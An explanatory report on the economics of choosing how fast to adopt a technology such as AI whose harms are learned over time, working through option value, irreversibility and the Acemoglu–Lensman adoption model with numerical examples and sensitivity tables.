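# How fast to adopt a powerful technology whose harms are learned over time

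## The choice of speed and the ideas needed to analyse it

Economists treat the adoption of a risky new technology as a problem of timing. The technology raises output now but may later turn out to do more harm than good, and by then people may depend on it too heavily to give it up. Evidence about the harm builds up over the years, and how much there is may depend on how widely people use the technology in the meantime. The problem is to choose how fast adoption should grow, where adoption means the share of the economy, or of potential users, that uses the technology at a given time.

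Environmental economists studied an early form of this problem in the 1970s, in which the irreversible step was clearing a forest or running a road through it. Generative artificial intelligence revived interest in the problem. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that they and outside experts could write shared safety protocols. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, noted that there was little economic analysis of whether slowing a promising technology ever makes sense, and built a model in which it does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made a different assumption about how society learns about harms and found a case for faster adoption. Both models rest on a few ideas, most of which fit into a small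 numerical example.

### Who chooses, and what counts as best

The models begin with a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses the adoption speed that is best for society as a whole. The planner's choice is a benchmark for judging what firms do when nobody directs them.

The planner ranks choices by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Economists call such a planner risk-neutral, because it values a one-in-four chance of gaining 100 the same as a certain gain of 25. So when the planner holds back on adoption, dislike of risk cannot be the reason. The planner also discounts, giving less weight to gains and losses the later they come. With a discount rate of ρ a year, a gain t years away is worth e^(−ρt) times as much as the same gain today. At 5% a year, a gain ten years away is worth about 61% as much.

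Firms choose differently from the planner when their use of the technology has externalities, meaning effects on people who have no part in the decision. If δ is the damage the technology does to everyone and γ is the part that the adopting firm bears, the planner weighs δ while the firm weighs only γ. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms that carry it.

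An externality can justify slower adoption even if everyone knows exactly what the technology will do. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models workers who lose routine jobs to AI and queue for a limited number of retraining places. The model fixes the eventual extent of automation, so the total number of jobs lost is the same at any speed. Faster adoption packs the losses into fewer years (doubling the speed doubles the peak flow into the queue), and some workers who face a long queue and low wages at the end of it leave the labour force for good. A firm that automates early ignores the delay it causes for other displaced workers, so the market adopts AI too fast. Fixing the extent of automation tilts this result somewhat towards slowness, because speed can bring gains forward but cannot add to them. Slowing down is only part of Levy Yeyati's remedy, because the best speed rises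 with the capacity to retrain.

Nobody in that model learns anything about hidden harms. Learning is a separate reason to care about speed.

### A technology with a 30% chance of harm

Suppose there are two periods and the planner does not discount the second. Using the technology brings a gain of 1 in each period. There is a 30% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period of use, leaving a net loss of 2. A society that does not use it gets 0.

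The expected value of one period's use is 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1. Suppose also that use is irreversible, so a society that adopts in the first period cannot stop in the second, whatever it has learned. Adopting now is then worth 0.2 over the two periods. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares adopting now with never adopting, would favour adopting now.

Society could also wait one period. Suppose the truth comes out by the second period whether or not anyone uses the technology, perhaps through laboratory research. Waiting gives up the first period's 0.1. In the second period, society adopts if the technology is safe, which has a probability of 0.7 and brings 1, and otherwise stays out and gets 0. Waiting is worth 0.7, three and a half times as much as adopting now. The advantage comes entirely from the harmful case, where waiting avoids a second-period loss of 2. Since that case has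 a probability of 0.3, waiting saves 0.6 in expectation, more than the 0.1 it gives up in the first period.

This is learning by waiting, in which evidence of harm arrives with time, no matter how little people use the technology. Discounting weakens the case for waiting, though not by much in this example, where waiting is still better unless the second period counts for less than a sixth as much as the first.

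### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Two articles established the principle in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs and concluded that in certain important cases the uncertainty itself calls for some restriction of the activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible commitments too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral. The same mistake is possible in this report's example, where the average damage of 0.9 per period is less than the gain of 1, so anyone who treated 0.9 as a certainty would adopt at once.

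Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists have measured it in two ways, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains the difference. Quasi-option value, which goes back to Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of waiting when society expects to learn minus the value of waiting when it does not. In the example, a society that waits and learns nothing can still adopt in the second period, which is worth 0.1, so the quasi-option value is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The measure that Dixit and Pindyck set out in 1994, by analogy with financial options, is the best society can do when it may act now or later minus the best it can do when it must act now or never, which is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

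The larger figure, 0.6, works as a notional tax on adopting now. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as the charge that would lead a decision-maker who ignores future information to the right choice. Without the tax, this person compares 0.2 from adopting now with 0.1 from adopting blind later, and adopts now. The tax lowers the 0.2 to −0.4, so the person waits.

An irreversible step can still be the right one, and Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher to make this point against a critic. If the chance of harm is µ, adopting now is worth 2(1 − 3µ) and waiting is worth 1 − µ. A now-or-never analysis favours adoption whenever µ is below one third. If society can wait, adopting at once is best only when µ is below one fifth. The two methods disagree when µ is between 20% and 33%, which includes the example's 30%. At 10%, society should adopt immediately even though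 adoption is irreversible.

The practical importance of option value is less clear. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's prediction in the laboratory and found strong support for it. People who expected more information before their later choices took less irreversible positions at the start. Evidence on the size of the effect in real decisions is thin. The OECD's survey *Quasi-option value* cites work by Bulte and colleagues (2002) on tropical forest in Costa Rica, where uncertainty did justify more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. The survey adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

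### Use that can stop, and use that cannot

If use is reversible and everything else stays the same, society can adopt the technology in the first period, learn whether it is harmful, and drop it if it is. Adopting now is then worth 0.1 in the first period and 0.7 in the second, or 0.8 in total, compared with 0.7 for waiting. Any damage from the first period remains even if society stops using the technology, and is already included in the 0.1.

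Real cases can also fall between the two extremes. Gans treats only the extremes, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman use a probability, η, that a user will be unable to stop after the harm comes to light. They illustrate this with chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even once everyone can see that they harm learning. In the example, adopting now is worth 0.8 − 0.6η, which beats waiting only if η is below one sixth, so even a one-in-five chance of getting stuck justifies a delay. The threshold is this low because the expected gain from the first period is so small. If a technology offered more at the start, adopting it immediately could be worthwhile at a much higher η.

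### When only use can reveal the truth

So far we have assumed learning by waiting. Under learning by doing, evidence of harm arrives only through use, and it arrives faster when more people use the technology. A society that waits has therefore learned nothing by the second period, when its best option is to adopt without evidence, which is worth 0.1. Adopting at the start is better because it is worth 0.2 even if use is irreversible.

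| How the truth comes out | Can use stop? | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time alone | No | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| With time alone | Yes | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Only through use | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only through use | Yes | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The two lower rows favour adoption for different reasons. When society cannot stop using the technology, it learns the truth too late to act on it, and adopting early is better only because it yields the expected 0.1 twice instead of once. When society can stop, the information is valuable because it can guide that decision. At a 40% chance of harm, first-period use has an expected value of −0.2, but adopting is still worthwhile if society can stop, because the second period is then worth 0.6. If society cannot stop, it should never adopt at that chance of harm.

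The distinction is older than the debate over AI. In the early 1980s Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusions need not hold if development itself produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this and called learning that comes from development dependent, and learning that doesn't independent. Drilling an exploratory well off the California coast is dependent learning, since only drilling shows whether there is oil in commercial quantities. Studying the medicinal value of a forest's plants is independent learning, since biologists can do it without felling any trees. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common when the uncertainty concerns environmental harm, but insisted that this is an empirical question. One exception is the release of genetically modified organisms, which Charlier uses in *Effet irréversibilité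 et information endogène* to show that the argument for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

Even then, society can usually learn something without adopting fully. Let a fraction x of the economy adopt irreversibly in the first period, and suppose that any use, however small, reveals the truth. The trial yields 0.1x in the first period. In the second period, everyone adopts if the technology is safe, and if it is harmful, only the fraction x bears the loss of 2. The total is 0.7 − 0.5x. A trial on a tenth of the economy is therefore worth 0.65, compared with 0.2 for full adoption and 0.1 for waiting. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a small trial is as informative as a large one. If harm shows only at scale, as it might with a technology that changes elections or labour markets, a small trial gives little protection. Fisher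 and Hanemann made the general point that, under dependent learning, the right policy depends on how quickly the returns to further trials diminish.

### How beliefs change while nothing happens

In the example the planner learns the truth all at once. More often the planner has to revise a probability, µ, bit by bit. This probability is called the prior before new evidence arrives and the posterior afterwards, and Bayes' rule is used to calculate the posterior from the prior and the evidence.

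Suppose that a harmful technology has a 50% chance of showing its harm within a year, and that a safe one never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 technologies like the one in the example, 300 are harmful, and 150 of these show it in the first year. That leaves 850 with a clean record, 150 of them harmful, so after a year without evidence of harm the posterior falls to 150/850, or about 18%. A planner who faced the two-period choice afresh at 18%, with learning by waiting and irreversible use, would adopt, because 18% is below the one-fifth threshold. The planner cannot count on this in advance, though, because there was a 15% chance that the year would bring proof of harm and raise µ to 100%. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, is still 30%.

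Acemoglu and Lensman use a constant arrival rate to follow beliefs continuously. They call the moment when the technology turns out to be harmful the disaster. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the disaster strikes in any short period is λ times the length of that period, however long society has already waited. The average wait is 1/λ. If λ is 0.1 a year, the average wait is ten years, and the chance that the disaster has still not struck after t years is e^(−0.1t), which is 37% after ten years.

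Bayes' rule then gives

µ(t) = µ(0)e^(−λt) / (µ(0)e^(−λt) + 1 − µ(0)).

From a prior of 30%, µ falls to about 14% after ten quiet years and to between 5% and 6% after twenty. It falls at the rate λµ(1 − µ), so it changes slowly when the planner is nearly certain either way. Because the planner does not know whether the technology is harmful, the planner's expected rate of disaster is µλ, which is 3% a year at the start and about 1.4% after ten quiet years.

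Those figures assume learning by waiting, so they hold however little society uses the technology. Under learning by doing, λ depends on adoption. If λ is proportional to adoption and a tenth of the economy uses the technology, the arrival rate is 0.01 a year, and µ falls only from 30% to 28% after ten quiet years. With no use, µ stays at 30% forever.

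## When time alone reveals the harm

When evidence of harm arrives with time alone, a planner learns just by waiting. Each year without such evidence lowers µ, and the planner only has to decide how much of the economy should use the technology in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman solve this problem for an economy with many sectors and find that adoption should start late, spread slowly and then speed up as harm looks less likely. With the numbers they choose, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, and the last sector adopts it in about year 43.

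### The economy before and after a disaster

The economy has so many sectors that each one is negligible. At any moment a sector uses either an old technology or a new one. With the old technology it produces QO, the quality of that technology. With the new one it produces αQN, where QN is the new technology's quality and α measures how well it suits the sector. The two qualities grow at constant rates gO and gN, with gN greater than gO. Total output is the sum of the sectors' outputs, and no sector's choice affects another's output.

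The new technology does no damage before a disaster strikes. Afterward, each sector that keeps using it causes damage of δQN a year. Damage grows with quality because Acemoglu and Lensman have misuse in mind, and a better tool can do more harm when misused. A language model that writes more fluently, for example, also writes more persuasive disinformation. They also assume that δ is at least as large as α, so a harmful technology destroys at least as much as it produces, and the planner switches back to the old technology wherever possible. With probability η, a sector using the new technology when the disaster strikes cannot switch back, and the damage there continues forever.

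This irreversibility is milder than in the two-period example, where adoption itself was irrevocable. Here a sector can drop the new technology at any time before the disaster, and it gets stuck only if it is using the technology when the disaster strikes. The chance of getting stuck is the same whether a sector adopted last week or thirty years ago. That fits poorly with Acemoglu and Lensman's own example of chatbots in schools, since teachers and pupils presumably grow more dependent on chatbots the longer they use them. If so, early use makes a sector more likely to get stuck, which the model leaves out, and the case for starting late is stronger than the one they make.

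### Adoption changes exposure and not knowledge

The planner's belief follows the rule from the previous section,

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ),

in which nothing refers to adoption. If the technology is harmful, the disaster arrives at rate λ whether every sector uses the technology or none does. A disaster that strikes when nobody is using the technology is only a piece of news, because no sector is there to be damaged or to get stuck. Adoption decides how many sectors the disaster catches and has no influence on when society finds out. Acemoglu and Lensman write that gradual adoption is best because it "enables greater learning", but in their model learning goes on at the same pace regardless. What gradual adoption does is let society act on the learning before more sectors are exposed.

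Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption that time alone reveals the harm by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in wide use. They were more candid in their 2023 working paper, where they called the assumption a natural benchmark that also kept the model tractable, and said that in practice early adoption might raise the risk or help people learn about it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) classes the model as learning by waiting and contrasts it with several models of learning by doing.

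Gans accepts the mathematics but disputes the assumption that harms will come to light without deployment, a kind of learning he calls "lab learning." *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, also describes the logic as sound but dependent on that assumption.

The assumption also makes the planner's problem much easier to solve. Write V for the value of the economy before a disaster, W for its value afterwards, Y for current output and x for the list of sectors that use the new technology. The planner's problem is then

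ρV = max {Y + µλ(E[W | x] − V)} + dV/dt,

where the planner picks x to make the part in braces as large as possible. Economists call this a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, and it reads like a statement about an investment. The left side is the return that the planner requires on V at the discount rate ρ. On the right are the sources of that return, namely current output, the expected change in value if the disaster strikes, and the steady drift in value while it does not. The list x affects only current output and the expected value after a disaster, and each of these is a sum over sectors. The planner can therefore take the sectors one at a time. Under learning by doing this would fail, because use in one sector would produce evidence for all the others.

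### When a single sector should switch

To decide whether a sector should use the new technology now, the planner compares what the sector would gain with what it would lose if the disaster struck now.

The gain is αQN − QO, the extra output of the new technology over the old.

The loss matters only if the sector gets stuck, since a sector that can go back is no worse off after the disaster than one that never adopted. A stuck sector permanently gives up the old technology's output, which starts at QO and grows at gO. A stream that grows at rate g and is discounted at rate ρ is worth 1/(ρ − g) times its current level, so the output given up is worth QO/(ρ − gO). The sector instead gets the new technology's output minus the damage, worth (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN), which is zero or negative because δ is at least α. The loss from getting stuck is the first value minus the second.

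The disaster strikes at the expected rate µλ, and a user then gets stuck with probability η. The sector should use the new technology if

αQN − QO > µλη [QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)].

This is equation 7 in the published article. Because µ falls over time and QN grows faster than QO, the gain eventually exceeds the expected loss in every sector. From then on, the sector should use the new technology unless the disaster strikes.

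Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a discount rate of 4%. The two technologies start at equal quality, and the old one grows 2% a year while the new one grows 2.6%. They set α to 1, η to one half and the initial µ to 20%. They set λ to 0.05 a year, which means that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damages are spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times the sector's output.

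In this example, a sector's damage would be twice its output, and all amounts are in units of the old technology's current output. In year 20 the new technology is 12.7% better than the old, so the gain is 0.127. Getting stuck would lose the old technology's output, worth 1/0.02 = 50, and bring a net damage of 1.127 a year, worth 1.127/0.014 = 80.5. The total loss is 130.5, or about 130 years of output. The chance of getting stuck in any one year is 8.4% × 5% × 50%, or 0.21%, so the expected loss is 0.275 a year. The sector should wait because this is more than twice the gain.

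By year 30 the gain has grown to 0.197. The loss from getting stuck has also grown, to 135.5, but the yearly chance of getting stuck has fallen to 0.13%, so the expected loss is 0.179. The gain has exceeded the expected loss since a little before year 29, so the sector should now be using the technology.

### The damage threshold

In the main version of the model, sectors differ only in the damage they would do. The planner can then work out the level of damage at which the gain exactly equals the expected loss, and every sector below that level should already be using the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this level the damage threshold, L, and their equation 8 defines it. Rearranged, it reads

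L = α + (ρ − gN) [(α − e^(−q))/(µλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)].

Here q is the logarithm of QN/QO, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. All quantities are per unit of the new technology's quality.

The current gain from using the new technology is α − e^(−q). Dividing it by µλη, the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology, gives the largest loss that the gain can justify risking. In year 30 the gain is 0.165 and the yearly chance is 0.00132, so the largest loss is about 125. Any sector that gets stuck loses the old technology's output, which is worth e^(−q)/(ρ − gO), or about 42. That leaves 83 for damage in excess of the new technology's output. Multiplying by ρ − gN turns this lifetime total into a yearly flow of 1.16, and adding back α, the output that offsets part of the damage, gives a threshold of 2.16. In year 30, sectors whose damage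 would be less than 2.16 times their output should therefore be using the technology.

Other things equal, L rises with the new technology's suitability and its lead over the old one, and falls as µ, λ or gO rises. It also falls as gN rises, because damages grow with quality. Adoption is the share of sectors whose damage is below L. Since damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, this share is (L − 1)/4.

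### Eighteen years of waiting, twenty-five of adoption

The formula gives the following path as long as no disaster strikes.

| Year | Probability of harm, µ | Lead of the new technology | Damage threshold, L | Share of sectors using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 13.2% | 6% | 0.59 | 0 |
| 20 | 8.4% | 13% | 1.13 | 3% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 20% | 2.16 | 29% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 27% | 4.10 | 78% |
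| 43 | 2.8% | 29% | 4.96 | 99% |

Adoption begins just after year 18, when L passes 1, and the last sector switches just after year 43. The published article rounds the second figure to about 40 years, and gives almost 60 if the new technology improves at 3.8% a year.

The initial 20% chance of a disaster consists of a 12% chance that it strikes before the first sector adopts the technology (when it hurts nobody), a 6% chance that it strikes during adoption, and a little over a 2% chance that it strikes after full adoption.

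Adoption increases both because µ falls and because the new technology's lead grows. If µ stayed at 20%, the growing lead alone would bring first use in year 37, about 19 years later than with learning. Adoption would never pass 70% of sectors, however good the technology became, and the most dangerous sectors would never adopt it.

Acemoglu and Lensman take some of these numbers from data and forecasts and choose the others. The old technology's growth rate matches trend growth in rich countries, and the new one's comes from the low end of a 2023 McKinsey forecast. The 20-year average wait, the even chance of getting stuck and the range of damages are stated assumptions. They set the 20% prior by doubling the median estimate of existential risk, about 10%, in a 2022 survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for the survey's 2023 round, or 10%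 on one of the four question wordings. Halving the prior to 10% would bring first use forward to year 12 and full adoption to year 32.

The long wait is partly a response to the size of the damages. If the disaster struck when every sector was using the new technology, half the sectors would return to the old one, and the rest would do damage averaging three times their output. The economy's net output would fall below zero and stay there, which is closer to the collapse of a civilisation than to a bad technology that people put up with.

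The range also leaves out sectors where the technology could do only modest harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Online Appendix*, let damages start from zero. The sectors with the smallest potential damage then adopt almost at once, and by year 18 the fifth of sectors whose damage would be smaller than their output have all adopted. The other four fifths adopt on the same dates as before. The 18 years in which nobody uses the technology therefore result from assuming that it could do severe harm in every sector.

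### Why adoption speeds up

Sectors with damages of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times their output switch in about years 18, 29, 35, 40 and 43. The gaps shrink from nearly eleven years to three and a half, so the adoption curve is convex, getting steeper over time.

Adoption accelerates even though learning slows down, because the threshold depends on the proportion by which µ falls. In percentage points, µ falls by almost seven in the first ten years and by only two between years 30 and 40. But the planner weighs each sector's damage by the probability that it happens, so if µ drops from 4% to 2%, the planner can accept roughly twice as much damage as before, just as after a drop from 20% to 10%. The threshold moves roughly with 1/µ. In the baseline, 1/µ equals 1 + 4e^(0.05t), which grows faster over time, from 5 to 7.6 in the first decade and from 19 to 31 in the fourth.

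Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the threshold is convex as long as the growth gap between the technologies, gN − gO, is below a limit that itself rises over time. The reason for the limit is that a fast-growing lead makes its largest contribution early and then fades, since the old technology's output soon becomes negligible by comparison. In the baseline the limit starts at 6.4 percentage points a year, and the model requires gN to be less than the discount rate, so the gap cannot exceed 2 points. The curve is convex all the way to full adoption. (The 2023 working paper has this inequality the wrong way round, and its abstract describes the best adoption path as "gradual and convex" where the published one has "gradual and typically convex".)

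Adoption is gradual only because sectors differ. Each sector adopts the technology all at once, because its gains and damages are both proportional to use and the planner learns nothing from a small trial. If every sector had the average damage of 3, the whole economy would switch in year 35. The adoption curve steepens partly because damages are spread evenly across sectors. If most sectors had damages near the middle of the range, adoption would start slowly, rise quickly and then level off, following the S-shaped curve seen in the spread of many ordinary products.

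The shape can even reverse. In another extension in the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman give every sector the same potential damage and let the sectors differ in α, their productivity with the new technology. The planner then sets a minimum productivity, and sectors above it adopt. If both technologies improve at the same rate g, the minimum is

e^(−q) + δ/(1 + (ρ − g)/(µλη)).

The first term is the productivity at which a sector matches the old technology. The second is a safety margin to cover the risk of getting stuck. When µ is small, this margin is nearly proportional to µ, so, like µ, it falls by the largest amounts in the early years.

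Suppose both technologies start out equal and grow at 2%, damage is 3 in every sector, productivity is spread evenly from 1 to 2 across sectors, and everything else keeps its baseline value. The safety margin then falls from 0.60 at the start to 0.42 after ten years, 0.29 after twenty and 0.12 after forty, and adoption rises from 40% to 58%, 71% and 88%. The best policy is to adopt the technology in a large part of the economy immediately and then slow down, even though the learning is exactly the same as in the baseline.

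People usually take from the model the advice given in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), that adoption should be slower at first and then accelerate. This holds if sectors differ mainly in how much harm the technology could do in them. If they differ mainly in how useful the technology is, the advice can be the opposite. Real sectors differ in both respects, and the appendix shows only that a wide enough spread of damages pushes the adoption curve towards convexity. In every version of the model, some sectors should wait.

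### How the dates move with the assumptions

Two of the numbers that Acemoglu and Lensman chose without data are η, the chance of getting stuck, and λ, the arrival rate of the disaster. The table changes one of them at a time and leaves everything else at the baseline.

| Assumption | First use | Full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: η = 0.5, λ = 0.05 | year 18 | year 43 |
| η = 0.1 | year 6 | year 22 |
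| η = 0.25 | year 12 | year 34 |
| η = 1 | year 25 | year 53 |
| λ = 0.01 (average wait 100 years) | year 8 | year 43 |
| λ = 0.02 (average wait 50 years) | year 13 | year 51 |
| λ = 0.1 (average wait 10 years) | year 17 | year 32 |
| λ = 0.2 (average wait 5 years) | year 13 | year 21 |

The less likely sectors are to get stuck, the earlier they should adopt, and if η were zero, every sector would adopt as soon as the new technology was better than the old. But cutting η to a fifth of its baseline only halves the time to full adoption, because the yearly chance of getting stuck is already falling as µ falls. Even at η = 0.1, the first sector should wait six years.

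A higher λ has two opposing effects. It makes a harmful technology more dangerous in any given year, which argues for delay, but it also makes a year without a disaster more reassuring, which brings adoption forward. Acemoglu and Lensman's result that the threshold falls as λ rises holds µ fixed, so it captures only the first effect. With both effects included, full adoption comes latest when the average wait for a disaster is around 50 years, because the yearly risk is then too large to ignore and the evidence comes too slowly to settle the matter. If harm tends to appear within five years, a couple of decades without a disaster is enough for every sector to adopt. If it takes a century, the yearly risk is so small that the first sectors can begin in year 8, but years without a disaster provide little reassurance, so the most dangerous sectors still wait until year 43.

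The technology's initial advantage matters as much as either of these. In the baseline, the new technology is no better than the old in year 0, so there is at first nothing to gain from taking a risk. If it began with a 25% lead, the least dangerous sectors would adopt it at once, and adoption would reach 13% in year 10, 36% in year 20 and 100% in year 34. The case for a long initial delay therefore applies to a technology that is not yet much better than the one it replaces.

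For the same reason, the exact date of adoption matters much less than the smooth curve suggests. In the sector with average damage, the best date is year 35. Compared with never using the technology, adopting it then yields a gain, discounted to year 0, of 13.7 years of the sector's initial output. Adopting at once yields only 2.7, because the sector takes on the risk when it is highest and gets almost nothing for it. The gain is 9.5 for adopting in year 10, 12.6 in year 20, and 13.1 in year 50. Adopting fifteen years early or late therefore loses less than a tenth of the possible gain, and being late loses about half as much as being early.

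## Why a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption

Faster improvement in a new technology can call for slower adoption, even though it raises what a society gives up by not using the technology. Proposition 2 of Acemoglu and Lensman shows this for technologies whose damage after a disaster is at least as large as their output and grows with their quality. After a certain date, a higher gN, the growth rate of the new technology's quality, means less adoption. That date comes earlier the higher gN already is, and as gN rises towards the discount rate ρ, adoption at any given date falls to zero.

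### Two reasons to go slower

Faster growth widens the new technology's lead. After 30 years, the lead is 20% if gN is 2.6%, as in the baseline, and 72% if gN is 3.8%. This is a reason to adopt sooner, but Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt later.

First, damages grow as fast as the technology does, so a sector stuck with a harmful technology does a little more damage every year, forever. At a discount rate of 4%, damage growing at 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its current yearly level. If it grows at 3.8%, its present value is 500 times that level.

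The second reason is that delay loses a smaller share of the total benefits when most of them lie far in the future. A ten-year delay loses 13% of the discounted value of a technology's output if the technology grows at 2.6%, but only 2% if it grows at 3.8%.

Both reasons depend on the gap between ρ and gN, which multiplies the bracket in the formula for the damage threshold L. In year 30, raising gN from 2.6% to 3.8% increases the bracket from 83 to 287, because the technology's lead is bigger, but shrinks the gap from 0.014 to 0.002. The threshold falls from 2.16 to 1.57, so fewer sectors should use the technology.

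As gN approaches ρ, the multiplier goes to zero while the bracket stays finite. L then falls toward α, the new technology's output per unit of quality, and no sector has damages below α. Every sector still adopts eventually as long as gN is below ρ, but the wait grows without limit as gN approaches ρ. With the other parameters at their baseline values, a technology improving at 3.99% a year would reach the last sector in year 113. The planner accepts this delay because the benefits extend so far into the future that waiting a century removes only a small part of them, and a sector stuck with the technology would do damage for just as long.

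### The second calibration

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with a second adoption curve, changing only gN, which they raise from 2.6% to 3.8%. The lower rate is based on the low end of a McKinsey forecast. The higher rate is based on the middle of that forecast, and it means the new technology grows 1.8 points faster than the old one. If no disaster strikes, the two paths are as follows.

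| Year | Share of sectors, gN = 2.6% | Share of sectors, gN = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 59 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-improving technology comes into use earlier, near year 9 instead of year 18. The first sectors to adopt are those whose damage would only just cancel their output. If they get stuck, they lose the old technology's output but do no net damage that could grow, so the wider lead matters most for them. Sectors with more to lose wait longer than they would with the slower-improving technology. The best adoption date moves from year 29 to year 37 where damage would be twice output, and from year 35 to year 48 where it would be three times output. The two curves cross near year 22.

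The comparison is less typical than it looks, because 3.8% is just below the 4% discount rate. The next table varies gN and holds the other baseline parameters fixed. Its last column gives the date from Proposition 2 after which a slightly higher gN would reduce adoption.

| gN | First use | Share in year 30 | Full adoption | Faster growth reduces adoption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | year 18 | 29% | year 43 | about year 250 |
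| 3.0% | year 13 | 40% | year 41 | year 35 |
| 3.5% | year 10 | 30% | year 46 | year 13 |
| 3.8% | year 9 | 14% | year 59 | year 10 |
| 3.9% | year 9 | 8% | year 70 | year 9 |

At a growth rate of 2.6%, slightly faster growth speeds up adoption in every sector, and the date in Proposition 2 falls two centuries after the last sector has switched. Raising the rate from 2.6% to 3.0% brings forward both first use and full adoption. Faster growth noticeably slows adoption while it is still under way only when the rate is above about 3%, and most of the slowdown occurs when the rate is within half a percentage point of the discount rate.

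The result also depends on the new technology improving faster than the old one forever. At 3.8%, more than 80% of the damage that the planner counts against a stuck sector would happen more than a century after the disaster, but the McKinsey forecast behind the 3.8% figure runs only to 2040. If the technology instead improved at 3.8% for thirty years after a disaster and at 2% from then on, the stream of damage would be worth 76 times its current level, not 500 times, and 94% of sectors should be using the technology in year 30. A long burst of fast growth is therefore a reason to adopt sooner, even if damages scale with quality.

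### Harm that the technology outgrows

In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman test the assumption that damages grow with quality by fixing each sector's damage at its initial size, again from one to five units, while the technology keeps improving. A harmful technology is then worth returning to once its output exceeds the old technology's output plus the fixed damage. In the worst sector this happens near year 55 if gN is 3.8% and near year 94 if it is 2.6%. Being stuck with the harmful technology causes a loss only until then, and faster growth shortens that period.

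With fixed damages the paradox disappears, because a higher gN always raises the threshold. When gN is 3.8%, full adoption comes near year 10 with fixed damages and year 59 with growing damages. When gN is 2.6%, it comes near years 21 and 43 respectively. Adoption is faster with fixed damages at both growth rates, so the assumption about damages affects the pace of adoption as well as whether the paradox occurs.

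Acemoglu and Lensman still consider growing damages the more natural assumption for generative AI. That is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but less obviously right for harms with a natural ceiling, such as the loss of a fixed number of jobs. Damages could also fall between these two cases, growing more slowly than the technology's output. The technology would then eventually outgrow them too, though it might take a very long time.

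The size of the damage matters as well as its growth. Under Proposition 4, a higher gN brings more adoption at every date in sectors whose damage would be smaller than their output. Even a harmful technology is worth using in these sectors in the long run, so getting stuck with it only means using it too early. For example, a sector whose damage would be half its output should return to the old technology after a disaster until the new one is twice as good, which happens in year 116 if gN is 2.6% and in year 39 if it is 3.8%. Before any disaster, the sector should start using the new technology in year 8 at the slower rate and in year 2 at the faster one.

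Some delay can still be best for these sectors even as gN approaches the discount rate. If the new technology starts with little or no lead, adoption among them is incomplete in that limit, while adoption among the sectors with large damages falls to zero.

The abstract of Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 draft left out the condition that damages must be large, but the published abstract includes it. In practice, a regulator won't know which kind of sector it is dealing with. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if damages are uncertain, any chance that they are large lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small. A sector can therefore call for caution even when large damages are unlikely.

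### Growth faster than the discount rate

In the model, gN must be below ρ. If the technology's output grew faster than the planner discounted it, its total value would be infinite with or without a delay, so the planner could not compare adoption dates. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 3.8% partly to stay within this limit. The top of the McKinsey range, 3.6 extra percentage points of growth, would have put gN at 5.6%.

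The most alarming forecasts are far outside it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade, one of the scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Even much lower forecasts come close to the limit. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters about the American economy. The median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year. If AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected 3.5% and the experts as a whole around 4%. These are forecasts for the whole economy, while gN describes the new technology alone, but in the model the economy's growth rate approaches gN once every sector has adopted.

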